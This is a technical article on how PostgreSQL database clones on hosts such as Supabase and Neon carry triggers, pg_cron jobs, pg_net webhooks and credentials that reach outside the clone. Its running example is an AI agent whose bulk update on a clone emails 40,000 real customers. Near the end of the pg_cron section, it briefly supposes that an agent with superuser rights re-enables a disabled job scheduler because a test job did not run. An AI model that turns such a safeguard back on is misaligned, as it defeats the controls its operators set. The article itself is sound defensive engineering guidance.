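# Side effects that escape from database clones: jobs, webhooks, replication and copied credentials

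## What a database clone copies, and how it can act outside itself

A database clone is a separate, writable copy of a database, made by any method. Development teams use clones to test changes planned for a live system, such as a new table layout or a mass correction of old records. If a change goes wrong, they delete the clone and start again. Several companies that host PostgreSQL, an open-source database system, now sell clones as a standard feature, including Supabase and Neon. Clones also seem well suited to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and runs its own commands. Neon's *Branching* documentation lists AI-driven development among the uses for short-lived clones.

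Suppose a shop asks an agent to tidy up the way it records orders. The agent gets a full clone of the production database, the one the shop runs on, and changes the status of 40,000 old orders from "sent" to "shipped". The orders table has a trigger, which is code that the database runs automatically when a row changes. This trigger calls an email service to tell the customer that a parcel is on its way. As a result, 40,000 people receive a message about a parcel that arrived long ago, even though no rows have changed in the production database.

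The shop is invented, but people have had this kind of accident for years. In SQLServerCentral's *The Test Mistake*, a database professional admits to testing software on a copy of production and sending thousands of emails to customers, whose real addresses were still in the copy. Mailtrap, a company that makes email-testing tools, traces its origin to a staging server (a rehearsal version of a live system) that sent 200,000 test emails to real users, in the first of five batches. Shift64's *The Staging Paradox* (2026) describes a shop's staging site that sent 800 abandoned-cart emails for carts the customers had already paid for, though the blog may mean this as an illustration. In such cases, the application running beside the copy probably sent the emails. A PostgreSQL clone can also send requests with no application attached, and whether it does depends first on how it was made.

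### Three ways to make a clone

A physical copy reproduces the database's stored files or disk pages. The manual page for PostgreSQL's own tool, *pg_basebackup*, describes the result as an exact copy of the files of the whole cluster, meaning all the databases that one server runs. A user cannot leave out a single table or database when making the copy. The backup chapter of the PostgreSQL manual rules out file-level copies of selected tables because a table's file is usable only together with the commit log, a separate set of files that records which transactions went through.

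Hosting services often create clones by copy-on-write, which lets a clone and its parent share the same stored data and saves only what changes afterwards. Neon uses this method for its branches, which are clones made through a host's branching feature. By default, a branch starts with everything its parent held, but Neon also offers branches with the table definitions and no rows. According to Neon's comparison of providers, Amazon's Aurora also clones by copy-on-write, while Amazon's RDS restores a snapshot to a new server. The method affects the cloning time and storage cost but not what the clone contains.

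Supabase's *Restore to a new project* shows most plainly what a clone copies. It is a guide to building a new project (a database with its surrounding services) from a backup of an old one. The restore copies the tables, the database accounts, the users' hashed passwords and the encryption root key, which keeps stored secrets readable. It also copies any enabled extensions, which are add-on packages that give PostgreSQL new abilities. Supabase names three that can act outside the database: pg_cron, which runs SQL commands on a schedule; pg_net, which sends HTTP requests; and Wrappers, which presents remote services as local tables. Their jobs start as soon as the restore completes, and Supabase provides no way to exclude or pause them beforehand. The guide also lists "database extensions and settings" among the things to reconfigure by hand, which seems to conflict with that warning. It is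 safer to assume that an extension enabled on the source is also active on the clone.

A logical copy rebuilds a database from SQL. PostgreSQL's export tool, pg_dump, turns the database into a script that another server runs. Someone can read and edit the script first, and the *pg_dump* manual page documents switches that leave out a chosen extension, the rows of a chosen table, or all subscriptions (the objects that make one database pull changes from another). When pg_dump includes subscriptions, it writes them in a form that makes no connection until someone reactivates them.

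Triggers, by contrast, are copied unchanged. In a full dump, the script creates them after loading the rows, so the load does not fire them. If someone loads only the rows into a database that already has its triggers, each row can fire them unless the dump includes commands to disable them. The PostgreSQL developers also warn that restoring a dump runs arbitrary code chosen by the source's superusers (accounts with unlimited rights), and that anyone who does not trust those superusers must inspect the SQL first. Even a company that trusts its own superusers can use this inspection to find forgotten triggers, such as one that sends email.

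Supabase recommends this route to customers who want to inspect cron jobs, webhook triggers or wrapper definitions before any of them runs. A webhook is an HTTP request sent automatically to a fixed address when an event occurs. The procedure exports accounts, schema and data to three separate files, and the customer enables webhooks in the new project by hand. The export doesn't include the encryption root key, so the stored secrets are unreadable in the new project unless someone moves the key as well. This is inconvenient in disaster recovery but useful on a test clone.

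The remaining method builds a new database from migration files instead of copying an existing one. Each file contains the SQL for one change to the schema (the definitions of tables, functions and so on). Many teams keep these files, and running them in order on an empty database reproduces the original's structure. According to Supabase's *Branching* guide, a branch connected to GitHub builds its schema from the migrations in the code repository, while a branch made in the dashboard uses the base project's migration history. A branch has no rows unless the team supplies a seed file of sample data or asks for the real data.

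A clone without customer data cannot email customers, which prevents the most common accident, but it can still act outside itself. A migration that created a trigger or scheduled a job in the original database will do the same in the clone. Supabase also turns on Database Webhooks in every branch and deploys the base project's Edge Functions, which are small programs it hosts alongside the database. However, it replaces login-provider secrets and mail-server passwords with placeholders until the team sets real ones.

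### Inside and outside the copied data

PostgreSQL stores trigger definitions, subscriptions and logins for other systems in system tables, and scheduled jobs in a table that belongs to an extension. A clone copies all of these along with the rest of the data. It doesn't copy what the machine or the hosting company keeps, unless there is some other reason to.

| | Physical copy | Logical copy | Rebuilt from migrations |
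|---|---|---|---|
| Tables and rows | All | All, unless left out | Tables; rows only from a seed file or a data option |
| Triggers and functions | Yes | Yes | If a migration creates them |
| Job definitions | Yes | If the extension marks its table for export | If a migration schedules them |
| Subscriptions | Yes | Yes, inactive at first | If a migration creates them |
| Stored logins and keys | Yes | Yes, but encrypted ones need their key | If a migration or seed file contains them |
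| Database accounts | Yes | Through a separate export | From the host or a migration |
| Server settings | If the files lie in the data directory | Only those tied to the one database, on request | From the host |
| Extensions' library files | No | No | No |
| Network rules, cloud permissions | No | No | No |

Whether a physical copy includes the server settings depends on where the configuration files are kept. pg_basebackup copies those in the data directory but skips most symbolic links. According to a proposed patch to the PostgreSQL backup chapter, administrators who keep the files elsewhere have to copy them separately. One of these settings, `shared_preload_libraries`, determines which libraries the server loads when it starts. If an extension depends on that setting and the new server lacks it, the job definitions are copied but nothing reads them. Two physical copies of the same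 database can therefore behave differently on two servers.

Hosts also copy some items from outside the database. A Supabase restore copies the source project's network restrictions, and a Supabase branch gets them too, along with the PostgreSQL settings. These restrictions cover only incoming connections, so they don't stop a clone from connecting to other systems.

Cloud permissions seem to belong entirely to the host server. In the University of Cambridge's recovery instructions for Google Cloud SQL, the operator looks up the service account, the identity a database server uses in Google's cloud, in Google's description of the server rather than in the database. This evidence is thin, but it fits the general pattern that a clone's cloud permissions depend on how someone sets up the new server.

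### Start, route and credential

An external side effect is a change that something in the clone causes outside it, such as a sent email, a card charge, or a write to another database. It happens only if all three of these conditions are met. First, something has to start it, such as a write that fires a trigger or a scheduled job that falls due. Second, there has to be a network route from the clone to the target. Third, the target has to accept the request, either because the clone presents a valid credential or because the endpoint doesn't require one.

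The shop's clone had all three. The agent's update started the trigger, and the clone's server could reach the email service over the internet, as the production server does. The trigger reads a table that contains the API key, the secret string the email service uses to identify a paying customer. The clone's copy of the key was valid, so the email service could not tell the two databases apart.

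Any of three repairs would have worked, though they are not equally dependable. Dropping the trigger prevents the request, but only for triggers someone has found. Blocking egress, the network traffic that leaves the clone, also covers triggers nobody has found. Blanking the key lets the trigger fire but makes the request fail, which is enough for this email service but doesn't protect an internal service that accepts any request from inside the company's network. On a Supabase restore, scheduled jobs may also run before someone can delete them.

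The SQLServerCentral editorial expresses regret over not scrubbing customers' addresses. That step is not on this list because it changes who receives the email without stopping it from being sent. This may be good enough for emails, but it would not stop a trigger from ordering stock from a supplier.

A clone can start work that neither the agent nor anyone else connected to it triggered. A background worker is a process that the database server starts by itself. PostgreSQL's *Background Worker Processes* chapter explains that an extension can register such a worker through `shared_preload_libraries`. The worker can then connect to a database and run transactions as a client would, with superuser rights unless its code names another account. It can be set to start as soon as the server enters its normal read-write state, which is when a clone restored from a backup becomes usable.

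Work that does come from a client runs in transactions. PostgreSQL's *Transactions* tutorial explains that a transaction bundles several steps so that either all of them take effect, on commit, or none do, on rollback. A statement sent without an explicit `BEGIN` is its own transaction and commits as soon as it succeeds. According to Supabase's *pg_net* guide, pg_net does not start an HTTP request until the transaction commits. If the shop's trigger used pg_net and the agent had opened a transaction, looked at the result and rolled back, no email would have gone out. Once the update has committed, a second update can restore the old statuses but cannot recall the emails, and depending on how the trigger is written, it may send another 40,000. Rollback also cannot undo contact that code makes with another system while the statement is still running, or undo the work of a background worker,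 which runs its own transactions.

### Isolation of storage and isolation of effects

Hosts describe clones as isolated, and this is true of their storage. A write to the clone goes to the clone's own storage and leaves the parent's rows unchanged. Neon calls a branch "isolated from its originating data, so you are free to play around with it". Databricks, whose Lakebase service also branches PostgreSQL databases by copy-on-write, promises that creating a role or revoking a permission on one branch has no effect on the others.

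Isolation of effects is a stronger property than storage isolation. It means that nothing done in the clone changes anything outside it. Storage isolation does not guarantee this. In the shop example, every production row stayed intact, but the emails were still delivered. Copy-on-write controls only where the clone's writes go on disk, so it has no effect on HTTP requests.

A clone can change its parent's rows even when storage isolation works as designed. Suppose the production database contains a stored login to itself, perhaps because a reporting job connects through it. The clone inherits that login. If something on the clone uses it to send an update, the parent carries out the update as it would for any other client.

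Supabase's restore guide describes new projects as "completely independent of their source" and says customers can modify and use them as desired. It then warns that copied extensions that carry out external operations start at once. Both statements are true if "independent" refers to storage, but a reader who stops after the first will probably take the word to mean more than that.

### What changes when an agent does the writing

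A developer who has worked at the shop for two years knows that changing the orders table sends mail, but an agent probably wouldn't. It has been told that the database is a clone and that it may change anything. It could query PostgreSQL for a list of triggers, but the assurance that the clone is safe removes its reason to look. Even finding the trigger may not be enough, because the trigger can call a function that only adds a row to a queue. The program that reads the queue and sends the message may be a background worker or may run outside the database.

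An agent can also cause more side effects than a person working by hand. Someone checking a change manually might edit three orders and notice an odd email. An agent fixing the whole table updates all 40,000 orders in one statement, and a per-row trigger fires 40,000 times before anyone has read the agent's first report. Neon also promotes running tests in parallel on several branches, each with its own computing resources. If the parent's nightly billing job is active on ten branches, billing runs ten more times each night.

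More careful instructions would help prevent some of these side effects. If the agent had been told to list the triggers first and roll back every trial, the shop's customers would not have been affected. But instructions control only what the agent does, and a copied job can run before the agent sends its first command.

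## Scheduled jobs that start running on the clone

PostgreSQL databases often run scheduled jobs through the pg_cron extension, which Citus Data wrote. Its documentation, *pg_cron*, lists 14 hosting services that support the extension, including Supabase, Neon and Amazon RDS. Most jobs do routine work such as deleting old records, but one example in the documentation calls a `process_payroll` procedure at noon on the last day of every month. If a clone contains this job and is running at that time, it will process the payroll too.

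### How pg_cron runs a job

pg_cron keeps each job as a row in a table called `cron.job`. The row contains the schedule, the SQL command, the database to run it in, the account to run it as, and the host and port of the server to connect to. An `active` column switches the job on or off.

If `shared_preload_libraries` includes pg_cron, the server starts a background worker that reads this table. At the start of each minute, the worker starts any jobs that are due. By default, it opens an ordinary client connection, logs in as the job's account and sends the command. If `cron.use_background_workers` is on, it starts a second background worker to run the command instead. pg_cron logs each run in the table `cron.job_run_details`.

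pg_cron stores jobs as rows in `cron.job`, so a physical copy contains all of them. A logical copy usually does too, because pg_cron 1.2.0 (August 2019) fixed a bug that kept `cron.job` out of pg_dump's output, according to Citus Data's *CHANGELOG.md*.

A hot standby is a second server that continuously applies the changes made on a primary server and accepts only read queries. pg_cron doesn't run jobs on a hot standby, but it starts running them automatically when someone promotes the standby to a writable server. Citus Data (2016) presented this as an advantage, because periodic jobs move to the replacement server when the primary fails. But promoting a standby is also a way to make a clone. In that case both servers run the same jobs, and nothing in `cron.job` distinguishes a clone from a replacement.

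How soon the first job runs depends on its schedule. Apache Cloudberry, a database derived from PostgreSQL, includes an adapted copy of the scheduler's code, Citus Data's *src/pg_cron.c* (2016). In this version, a job with the schedule `@reboot` runs as soon as the scheduler starts. For a job that repeats every few seconds, the timer starts when the scheduler first loads the job, according to a comment in Apache's *task states*. Every other job waits at least until the next minute begins. The scheduler doesn't catch up on runs that fell due between the backup and the restore, so a clone of last week's backup won't run a week of jobs at once. But if a job runs every minute, there are less than 60 seconds to log in and stop it.

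### Restoring a Supabase project

When a customer restores a Supabase backup to a new project, the copied scheduled jobs become active before the customer can access the project. The customer picks a backup or, with the point-in-time recovery add-on, an exact moment to restore from. Supabase then creates the project, copies the database into it and makes it available in the dashboard. Supabase advises customers to review the new project thoroughly once it is available.

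Supabase's guide also includes an instruction to reconfigure extensions by hand, but Supabase doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that the jobs carry over while some of the extensions' settings go back to their defaults.

Customers can keep the jobs from starting by using a logical restore instead. Those with point-in-time recovery may also be able to do it by setting every job to inactive on the production database, noting the time, switching the jobs back on and restoring to that time. Since `active` is a column in the copied table, the jobs should be inactive in the new project. Supabase doesn't describe this method, and it briefly interrupts production's jobs, so a team should try it with a harmless job first.

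### Neon and the sleeping compute

Neon separates the stored data from the compute, which is the server that runs PostgreSQL on that data. The jobs are part of the data, but pg_cron also depends on a compute setting, `cron.database_name`, which specifies the database that contains its tables. According to Neon's *The pg_cron extension*, a customer has to set this on a particular compute through Neon's API, restart the compute and then create the extension.

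A child branch that includes the parent's data therefore has the parent's jobs, but a different compute serves it. Neon's guide to the extension doesn't address whether the new compute inherits `cron.database_name`. If the compute inherits the setting, the jobs run on every such branch. If it doesn't, pg_cron probably looks in the default database, `postgres`, and ignores jobs stored anywhere else. A team can test this by scheduling `SELECT 1` every minute on the parent, creating a branch and checking the branch's `cron.job_run_details` for runs that started after the branch was created. Earlier entries are copied from the parent.

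Jobs on Neon run only while the compute is active, and an idle compute wakes when it receives a query. If a branch has working jobs, an agent can therefore start them by connecting to it, even just to read a table. An `@reboot` job would probably run again each time the compute wakes, because the scheduler restarts.

pg_cron has a master switch, `cron.launch_active_jobs`, but Neon's customers can't change it themselves. They have to ask Neon's support staff and then restart the compute. PlanetScale's *pg_cron*, from another PostgreSQL host, describes a dashboard where customers can choose a branch and turn the switch off for that branch. On Neon, customers can still delete jobs with `cron.unschedule`. Doing this on a branch removes only the branch's copy of the job, but they have to wake the compute to do it.

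Neon recommends a separate feature, scheduled Function Triggers, for most scheduled work, and suggests keeping pg_cron for maintenance inside a database whose compute is always on. Copied pg_cron jobs are less risky for a team that follows this advice, because maintenance rarely affects anything outside the database.

### Jobs that migrations recreate

A branch built from migration files can have scheduled jobs even without the production data. If a migration calls `cron.schedule`, running it on the branch adds the job to the branch's `cron.job` table, and the job runs on its normal schedule if pg_cron is running there.

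Supabase's branching guide doesn't cover scheduled jobs, but this result follows from how Supabase builds branches. Some jobs are harmless on an empty database. For example, a command that deletes old orders finds none to delete. However, a job that sends a daily sales report may send a report of zero sales to the people who receive the real one.

The jobs on such a branch can also differ from those in production. If someone created a job by hand without adding it to a migration, the branch won't have it. If someone switched a job off by hand in production, the migrations will create it switched on in the branch. This second case is easy to miss, because someone who sees that the job is inactive in production may assume it is inactive on the branch too.

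How long the jobs run depends on the type of branch. Supabase deletes a preview branch when someone merges or closes its pull request (a proposed code change). It doesn't delete or pause persistent branches for inactivity, so a job on a forgotten staging branch can run for months. A team can keep the jobs from running on branches by moving its `cron.schedule` calls out of the migrations into a script that runs only on production.

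### A clone that connects to the original server

Worse, the host and port in each job row can cause a job on the clone to run its command in the production database.

Suppose production runs on port 5432 of a machine, and a developer starts a physical copy on port 5433 of the same machine. Every copied job still has the host `localhost` and the port 5432. When a job is due, the clone's scheduler therefore connects to production. A job that deletes old records then deletes them from production, even though the two databases have separate storage.

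The code in Apache Cloudberry supports this account. In Citus Data's *src/job_metadata.c* (2016), the function that schedules a job saves the server's port in the job's row. When the job is due, the scheduler passes the saved host and port to the connection function without checking whether they belong to the server it is running on. Cloudberry's copy is an adaptation, but Citus Data's current documentation shows the same host and port columns in `cron.job`. pg_timetable's *Migration from others schedulers*, a guide to moving jobs from pg_cron, also uses these columns as each job's connection details.

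Alibaba Cloud's *pg_cron* warns that on older versions of its PolarDB database, restarting a cluster changes its port, and jobs then fail because they still use the old one. The jobs fail instead of reaching another server, presumably because nothing suitable is listening on the old port. There seems to be no public report of a clone's job running on the original through a stale port, so this risk is inferred from the code.

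This can happen only if production accepts the login from the clone's scheduler. It often will, because production's own scheduler needs to log in the same way. To allow that, Citus Data suggests either letting the job's account connect from the same machine without a password or saving the password in a file that the connection software reads. The first method would also admit the clone's scheduler. The second would too if both servers run under the same operating-system account, since they would then normally read the same file.

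The job would then run twice on production, once from each scheduler. pg_cron normally prevents two runs of the same job from overlapping, but each scheduler tracks only the runs it started. The clone would also log its run as a success in its own `cron.job_run_details`, so someone reading that log would think the command had run on the clone.

Most hosted clones avoid the problem because each has its own machine or container, where `localhost` means the clone itself. The exception is a job whose row contains a real host name, which administrators can set through `cron.host`. A clone anywhere on the network could then connect to the original. A logical copy includes the saved host and port. A job that a migration creates gets the new server's port, so its port isn't stale.

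An administrator who wants the jobs to run on the clone can correct the host and port directly in `cron.job`, since `cron.alter_job` has no option for either. Another option is to turn on `cron.use_background_workers` before the clone starts. In Cloudberry's code, the worker then receives only the job's database, account and command, and connects to the server it is running in.

### What the extra runs do

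If a team gives agents 20 clones and each clone is live for two hours, a job scheduled every five minutes runs 24 times on each clone and 480 times in total, on top of its normal runs in production. The number would be lower on a host that suspends idle clones. If each clone were running for only 30 of its 120 minutes, there would be 120 extra runs.

For rare jobs, the timing matters more than the total. The monthly payroll job runs only on clones that are live at noon on the last day of the month. If all 20 clones are live then, it runs 20 extra times within the same minute.

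Many scheduled jobs have no side effects outside the clone, as long as they connect to the clone and not to the original database. These jobs work only within the database, for example by deleting expired rows, moving old orders to an archive table or running `VACUUM`, PostgreSQL's command for reclaiming unused space.

Scheduled jobs can still spoil work on the clone. Every Saturday, one of Citus Data's example jobs deletes all events more than a week old. Suppose a company restores a two-week-old backup to recover events that someone deleted by mistake. Every event in the clone is more than a week old, so if the clone is running on Saturday morning, the job deletes the events the company was trying to recover. A similar job could also confuse an agent, which might see rows disappear and conclude that its own change had removed them.

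Other jobs affect systems outside the database. Supabase's *Cron* describes the company's interface to pg_cron and lists HTTP requests as a standard type of job alongside SQL commands. On a clone, such a job sends its request to the address in its command. Jobs can also write to a remote database through a foreign table, which PostgreSQL presents like a local table.

A job's command may not show whether it reaches outside the clone. `CALL process_payroll()` could update a single table or send payment instructions to a bank, and the only way to tell is to read the procedure's code. Even a plain `UPDATE` can reach outside through a trigger, as the shop's did. Sorting the jobs therefore requires tracing each command through the functions and triggers it sets off. Any job that nobody has time to trace should be treated as one that reaches outside.

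Users of Oracle's products have had trouble with both successful and failed jobs on clones. McDonald (2022), in *after you clone your pluggable database*, describes people receiving a second copy of a task-list email because a cloned Oracle database was running the original's jobs. In a forum post, *Removing Scheduled Jobs After Clone*, an Oracle customer describes jobs that failed on a clone because their credentials were not copied. The customer was happy for the jobs to fail, but the system still sent failure emails, some of them to end users. Removing a job's credentials therefore doesn't prevent unwanted emails if something else reports the job's failures.

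### Three ways to switch the jobs off

pg_cron's users can turn off the master switch, deactivate jobs one at a time, or stop the server from loading the extension.

| | `cron.launch_active_jobs = off` | `cron.alter_job` with `active := false` | Removing pg_cron from `shared_preload_libraries` |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stops | All jobs | One job per call | The scheduler itself |
| When it takes effect | When the server reloads its settings | Shortly after the change commits | When the server restarts |
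| Can it be in place before the clone first starts? | Yes, in the configuration file | Only if someone deactivates the job on the source before the copy | Yes, in the configuration file |
| Does it stop jobs that an agent adds later? | Yes | No | Yes |
| First pg_cron version | 1.6.0 (August 2023) | 1.4.0 (September 2021) | Any |

The master switch suits most clones that a team runs itself. If it is set in the configuration file before the server first starts, no copied job can run. The team can also change the setting later with `ALTER SYSTEM` and `SELECT pg_reload_conf()`, without a restart, but jobs can run in the meantime.

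`cron.alter_job` is better when a clone needs some of its jobs, for example to test the archiving job while the payroll job is off. The change is saved in the job's row, so it survives a restart, but before version 1.5.0 a bug let inactive `@reboot` jobs run. Deactivating a job that is already running may be too late. Alibaba Cloud says such a job moves to an error state, but this doesn't undo any request the job has already sent.

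Anyone switching jobs off individually can also easily miss one. pg_cron shows ordinary accounts only the jobs they created, so a superuser or an account with the `bypassrls` right has to make the list. An agent that checks `cron.job` from an ordinary account may find it empty while another account's jobs are running.

Removing pg_cron from `shared_preload_libraries` is the most thorough method, because the server never starts the scheduler. The administrator has to leave any other libraries in the setting, since the clone may need them. Migrations that install pg_cron or schedule a job will probably fail on such a clone, so the master switch is more practical for testing migrations.

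An Oracle administrator can automate this step inside the database with McDonald's trigger, which runs after cloning and disables the copied jobs. PostgreSQL has no event that fires after cloning, so whatever creates the clone has to change the configuration before starting the server.

An agent with superuser rights can turn the master switch back on and reload the settings without a restart, and it might do so because a job it was testing didn't run. If the agent uses an ordinary account, it can still schedule jobs where it has permission, but it can't make them run while the switch is off.

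## HTTP requests sent by triggers and pg_net

Triggers still fire when pg_cron is off, because PostgreSQL runs them as part of the agent's own writes. On Supabase, a trigger like the shop's usually sends HTTP requests through pg_net.

### One update, step by step

Suppose an agent marks an order as shipped on a clone that has pg_net. PostgreSQL changes the row and runs the trigger's function, which calls `net.http_post` with the email service's address and the details of the order. The call adds a row to a queue table, `net.http_request_queue`, and returns a request number without contacting the email service. The queue row contains the request's method, address, headers, body and time limit.

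When the transaction commits, the queue row becomes visible to other sessions, including pg_net's background worker. According to the extension's README, Supabase's *A PostgreSQL extension that enables asynchronous (non-blocking) HTTP/HTTPS requests with SQL*, the worker regularly checks the queue and sends the requests it finds. It then deletes the row and saves the reply in the `net._http_response` table for six hours by default.

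This design prevents a slow web service from delaying the update. It also hides the request from the agent, which sees only that its update succeeded. The table of replies has no column for the address, so an agent that checks it will find the status code and the reply's text but may not be able to tell who received the request.

### Webhooks with the address built in

Supabase's *Database Webhooks* describes the company's webhooks as a convenience wrapper around triggers that use pg_net. A customer picks a table in the dashboard and chooses which events should send a request: inserts, updates or deletes. Supabase then creates the trigger. The shop's webhook might look like this:

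```sql
create trigger order_shipped
after update on public.orders
for each row execute function supabase_functions.http_request(
  'https://mail.shop.example/shipped', 'POST',
  '{"Content-Type":"application/json"}', '{}', '5000');
```

The trigger's definition includes the address, method, headers, URL parameters and time limit in milliseconds as arguments, so the clone's webhook calls the same address as production's.

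The service at that address receives little information that could distinguish the clone's requests from the original database's. The request body contains the event type, the table and schema names, and the row before and after the change, none of which identifies the database. Supabase's demonstration of webhooks creates a customer in Stripe, a payment service, each time someone adds a row to a `profiles` table. If an agent adds 500 test profiles to a clone with this webhook, the shop gets 500 fake customers in its real Stripe account.

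A webhook can also call one of the project's Edge Functions, and the dashboard can add the project's secret key to the headers. A Supabase restore doesn't copy Edge Functions, but the webhook still works on the clone because its URL points to the original project. If the function writes to its own project's database, an update that triggers the webhook on the clone changes rows in production.

For webhooks that a migration creates, Supabase suggests keeping the project's address and key in Vault, its encrypted store for secrets. The trigger's function looks them up each time it runs, and the team enters them separately in each project, outside the migrations. A restore from a backup includes Vault and its encryption key, so the clone calls production. On a branch built from migrations, Vault starts without these values, so the function has no address to call. The queue table requires one,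 so the agent's insert should fail with an error until the team enters the branch's own address. This hinders testing, but it also prevents the request.

Neon's branches may not have pg_net. Replies from 2025 in the forum thread *Extension request* indicate that Neon didn't offer it, and they recommend outside services that watch the database for changes. With such a service, an update on a branch causes a request only if someone has connected the service to that branch.

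### What rollback prevents

Rolling back an update also stops its pg_net request, because the request's queue row belongs to the same transaction. `net.http_post` has still returned a request number by then, so an agent shouldn't report that number as proof that the request was sent.

Rolling back doesn't cancel a request made with the older http extension, because the service already has the request by the time the agent can roll back. According to its README, *PostgreSQL HTTP Client*, the extension is meant to let a trigger call a web service, either to get a result back or to prompt the service to refresh itself. To return a result, the extension has to send the request while the statement is running. Pigsty, a packaged distribution of PostgreSQL, warns that the database process waits for the remote service inside the SQL statement.

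A failed statement causes the same problem. Suppose a trigger uses the http extension to call a service once per row, and the 9,000th call raises an error. PostgreSQL undoes the whole update, but the service has already received the first 8,999 requests. An agent that corrects the error and tries again will send them a second time.

If every trigger that an update fires uses pg_net, running the update in a transaction and rolling it back is safer than committing it on a clone, because only a committed update calls the production addresses in the triggers. Rolling back would also prevent these calls on production, but the transaction would lock production's rows while it ran, so it makes more sense for the agent to run the update on the clone and roll it back there.

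The agent can also use the transaction to find out what the update would send. A session can see its own uncommitted rows, so this query, run after the update and before the rollback, counts the waiting requests for each address:

```sql
select url, count(*) from net.http_request_queue group by url;
```

This finds requests from triggers that nobody knew about, but only if they go through pg_net. Someone should first search the trigger functions for calls to the http extension, to avoid sending unexpected requests through it.

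Some changes can't be tested without committing them. `VACUUM` and `CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY` can't run inside a transaction, and a migration that uses several separate transactions can't run inside a single one. PostgreSQL also postpones some constraint checks until commit if the table is defined that way, so a rolled-back trial can miss an error unless the agent runs `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE` before rolling back.

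The agent's tools can also make the rollback ineffective. If a tool opens a new connection for each command, `BEGIN` starts a transaction on one connection, but the update runs on another and commits automatically, so the later `ROLLBACK` doesn't undo it. Sending the whole trial as one script over one connection avoids this.

### An update of 10,000 rows

Suppose the agent updates 10,000 orders in one statement and commits. The shop's webhook is a row-level trigger, so it fires 10,000 times and adds 10,000 requests to the queue. It fires even for orders whose status was already "shipped", because PostgreSQL runs the trigger for every row that an `UPDATE` touches. A second webhook on the same table would double the total. A trigger that fires once per statement could instead combine all the rows into a single request.

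By default, pg_net's worker takes at most 200 requests from the queue at a time, so it needs 50 batches. Supabase says the extension can reliably send up to 200 requests per second. At that rate, the worker finishes in about 50 seconds.

pg_net may be slower in practice. Stacksync, a company that sells data-synchronization software, measured 74 requests per second with the default settings in Supabase's Docker version. At that rate, the 10,000 requests would take about two and a quarter minutes. Stacksync has a commercial reason to make pg_net look slow, and it tested on a local setup, so its figure is best treated as a rough lower estimate of pg_net's speed.

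In Stacksync's test, 528 requests, about 5% of the total, failed without a status code. The receiving service may still have acted on them, because a reply can come too late for pg_net to record it. After an accident, an operator should therefore treat every request that left the queue as possibly delivered.

The agent's update may take only a second or so, and the first requests leave almost immediately after it commits. If an operator notices the problem and reacts within 30 seconds, about 6,000 requests have gone out at Supabase's rate, or 2,200 at Stacksync's. These are the remaining requests that the operator could still stop:

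| Time after the commit | Left at 200 requests per second | Left at 74 requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8,000 | 9,260 |
| 30 seconds | 4,000 | 7,780 |
| 60 seconds | 0 | 5,560 |
| 120 seconds | 0 | 1,120 |

One way to stop the waiting requests is to run `DROP EXTENSION pg_net`, which Supabase says deletes them all without sending them. The batch that the worker is sending at that moment, up to 200 requests, may still go out. Any later update that fires the webhook will fail because the function it calls no longer exists, but this matters little on a disposable clone. Deleting the whole clone also works if the host can do it quickly.

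A normal restart of the clone doesn't help, because the queue survives a clean shutdown and the worker then continues. An immediate shutdown, which PostgreSQL treats as a crash, empties the queue.

### Requests already waiting when the copy is made

A crash empties the queue because both of pg_net's tables are unlogged. PostgreSQL doesn't record changes to unlogged tables in its write-ahead log, which it uses to repair data after a crash. It can't repair these tables without the log, so it empties them. Supabase lists the loss of their data in a crash or unclean shutdown as a limitation of pg_net.

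This limitation is helpful for clones. Most physical copies come from a running server, and PostgreSQL has to repair them before opening them, as it would after a crash. Any requests that were queued on production disappear from the clone, and production's worker sends them once. This should apply to Supabase restores, copies made with pg_basebackup and storage snapshots of a running server. A promoted standby should also start with an empty queue, because it receives its changes through the write-ahead log.

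The exception is a copy of the files made after a clean shutdown. If 300 requests were waiting at shutdown, both production and the clone will send them after starting. The operator can prevent this by stopping writes and letting the queue empty before shutting production down.

A logical copy should start with an empty queue. pg_dump leaves out the rows of an extension's own tables unless the extension marks them for export, and Supabase's documentation doesn't mention pg_net doing so. A database built from migrations gets a new queue when a migration installs pg_net.

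However, a new queue can fill before the agent connects. On a Supabase branch, the migrations create the webhook triggers, and then the seed file inserts the sample data. If the file contains 1,000 orders and the table has a webhook for inserts, creating the branch may send 1,000 requests. The seed file can prevent this by disabling the webhooks while it runs.

Some teams also keep their own record of requests so they can retry failed ones, and Supabase includes a design for this in the README. The tracking table is an ordinary table, so a clone copies all of it, including the addresses and headers. The design's retry query looks for failed replies in `net._http_response`, so it shouldn't immediately resend production's old failures on a clone where that table is empty, but a different retry program might.

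### Cloud functions called from SQL

Amazon's RDS and Aurora offer an extension called aws_lambda. It lets SQL code run a Lambda function, which is a small program hosted by AWS. A trigger can use it to send an email or charge a card, much as a Supabase trigger can call an Edge Function.

According to AWS, a Lambda call uses the type `RequestResponse` by default, and the statement waits for the function's result. An agent therefore can't undo the call by rolling back. With the other type, `Event`, the statement doesn't wait for the function to finish, but the request still reaches Lambda while the statement is running.

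The trigger needs a cloud permission that is not stored in the database. AWS tells operators to create a role that allows the call, then attach it to a named Aurora cluster with a separate command. RDS has an equivalent command for a named database server. The extension can't call Lambda until the operator has set up both this permission and a network connection to Lambda.

A clone copies the extension, the trigger and the name of the Lambda function, but it is a new cluster or server with its own name, which suggests that it starts without the role. AWS's setup instructions don't address clones or restored copies, though, so this isn't safe to assume. The script that creates the clone might also attach the role, especially if the team uses the same script to build production. An operator can check with `describe-db-clusters` for Aurora or `describe-db-instances` for RDS, which list the attached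 roles.

If the clone has the role, the operator should detach it from the clone but not change or delete the role, since production may be using it too. The clone's calls to Lambda will then fail. Unless the trigger's function handles the error, the update that fired the trigger will also fail, and the agent can't test that update until someone disables or replaces the trigger.

Administrators can also block the call with database permissions. In Aurora MySQL, they can revoke the `AWS_LAMBDA_ACCESS` role, as AWS's *Invoking a Lambda function with an Aurora MySQL native function* explains. In PostgreSQL, they can revoke the right to run `aws_lambda.invoke`, although this has the same weakness as revoking the right to run pg_net's functions.

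### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ in which requests they miss and in how closely the clone still behaves like production.

| Remedy | What it misses | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the webhook triggers | Triggers nobody has found, new triggers, and functions that send requests directly | Small, if the other triggers stay on |
| Change addresses to a test receiver | Addresses nobody has found | Very small, if the replies are realistic |
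| Revoke the right to run the HTTP functions | Superusers and functions that run with their owner's rights | Updates that fire the trigger fail |
| Set `session_replication_role` to `replica` | Other sessions and triggers set to fire always | Large, because foreign-key checks are off too |
| Point pg_net's worker at an empty database | The http extension and aws_lambda | Small, but no replies arrive |

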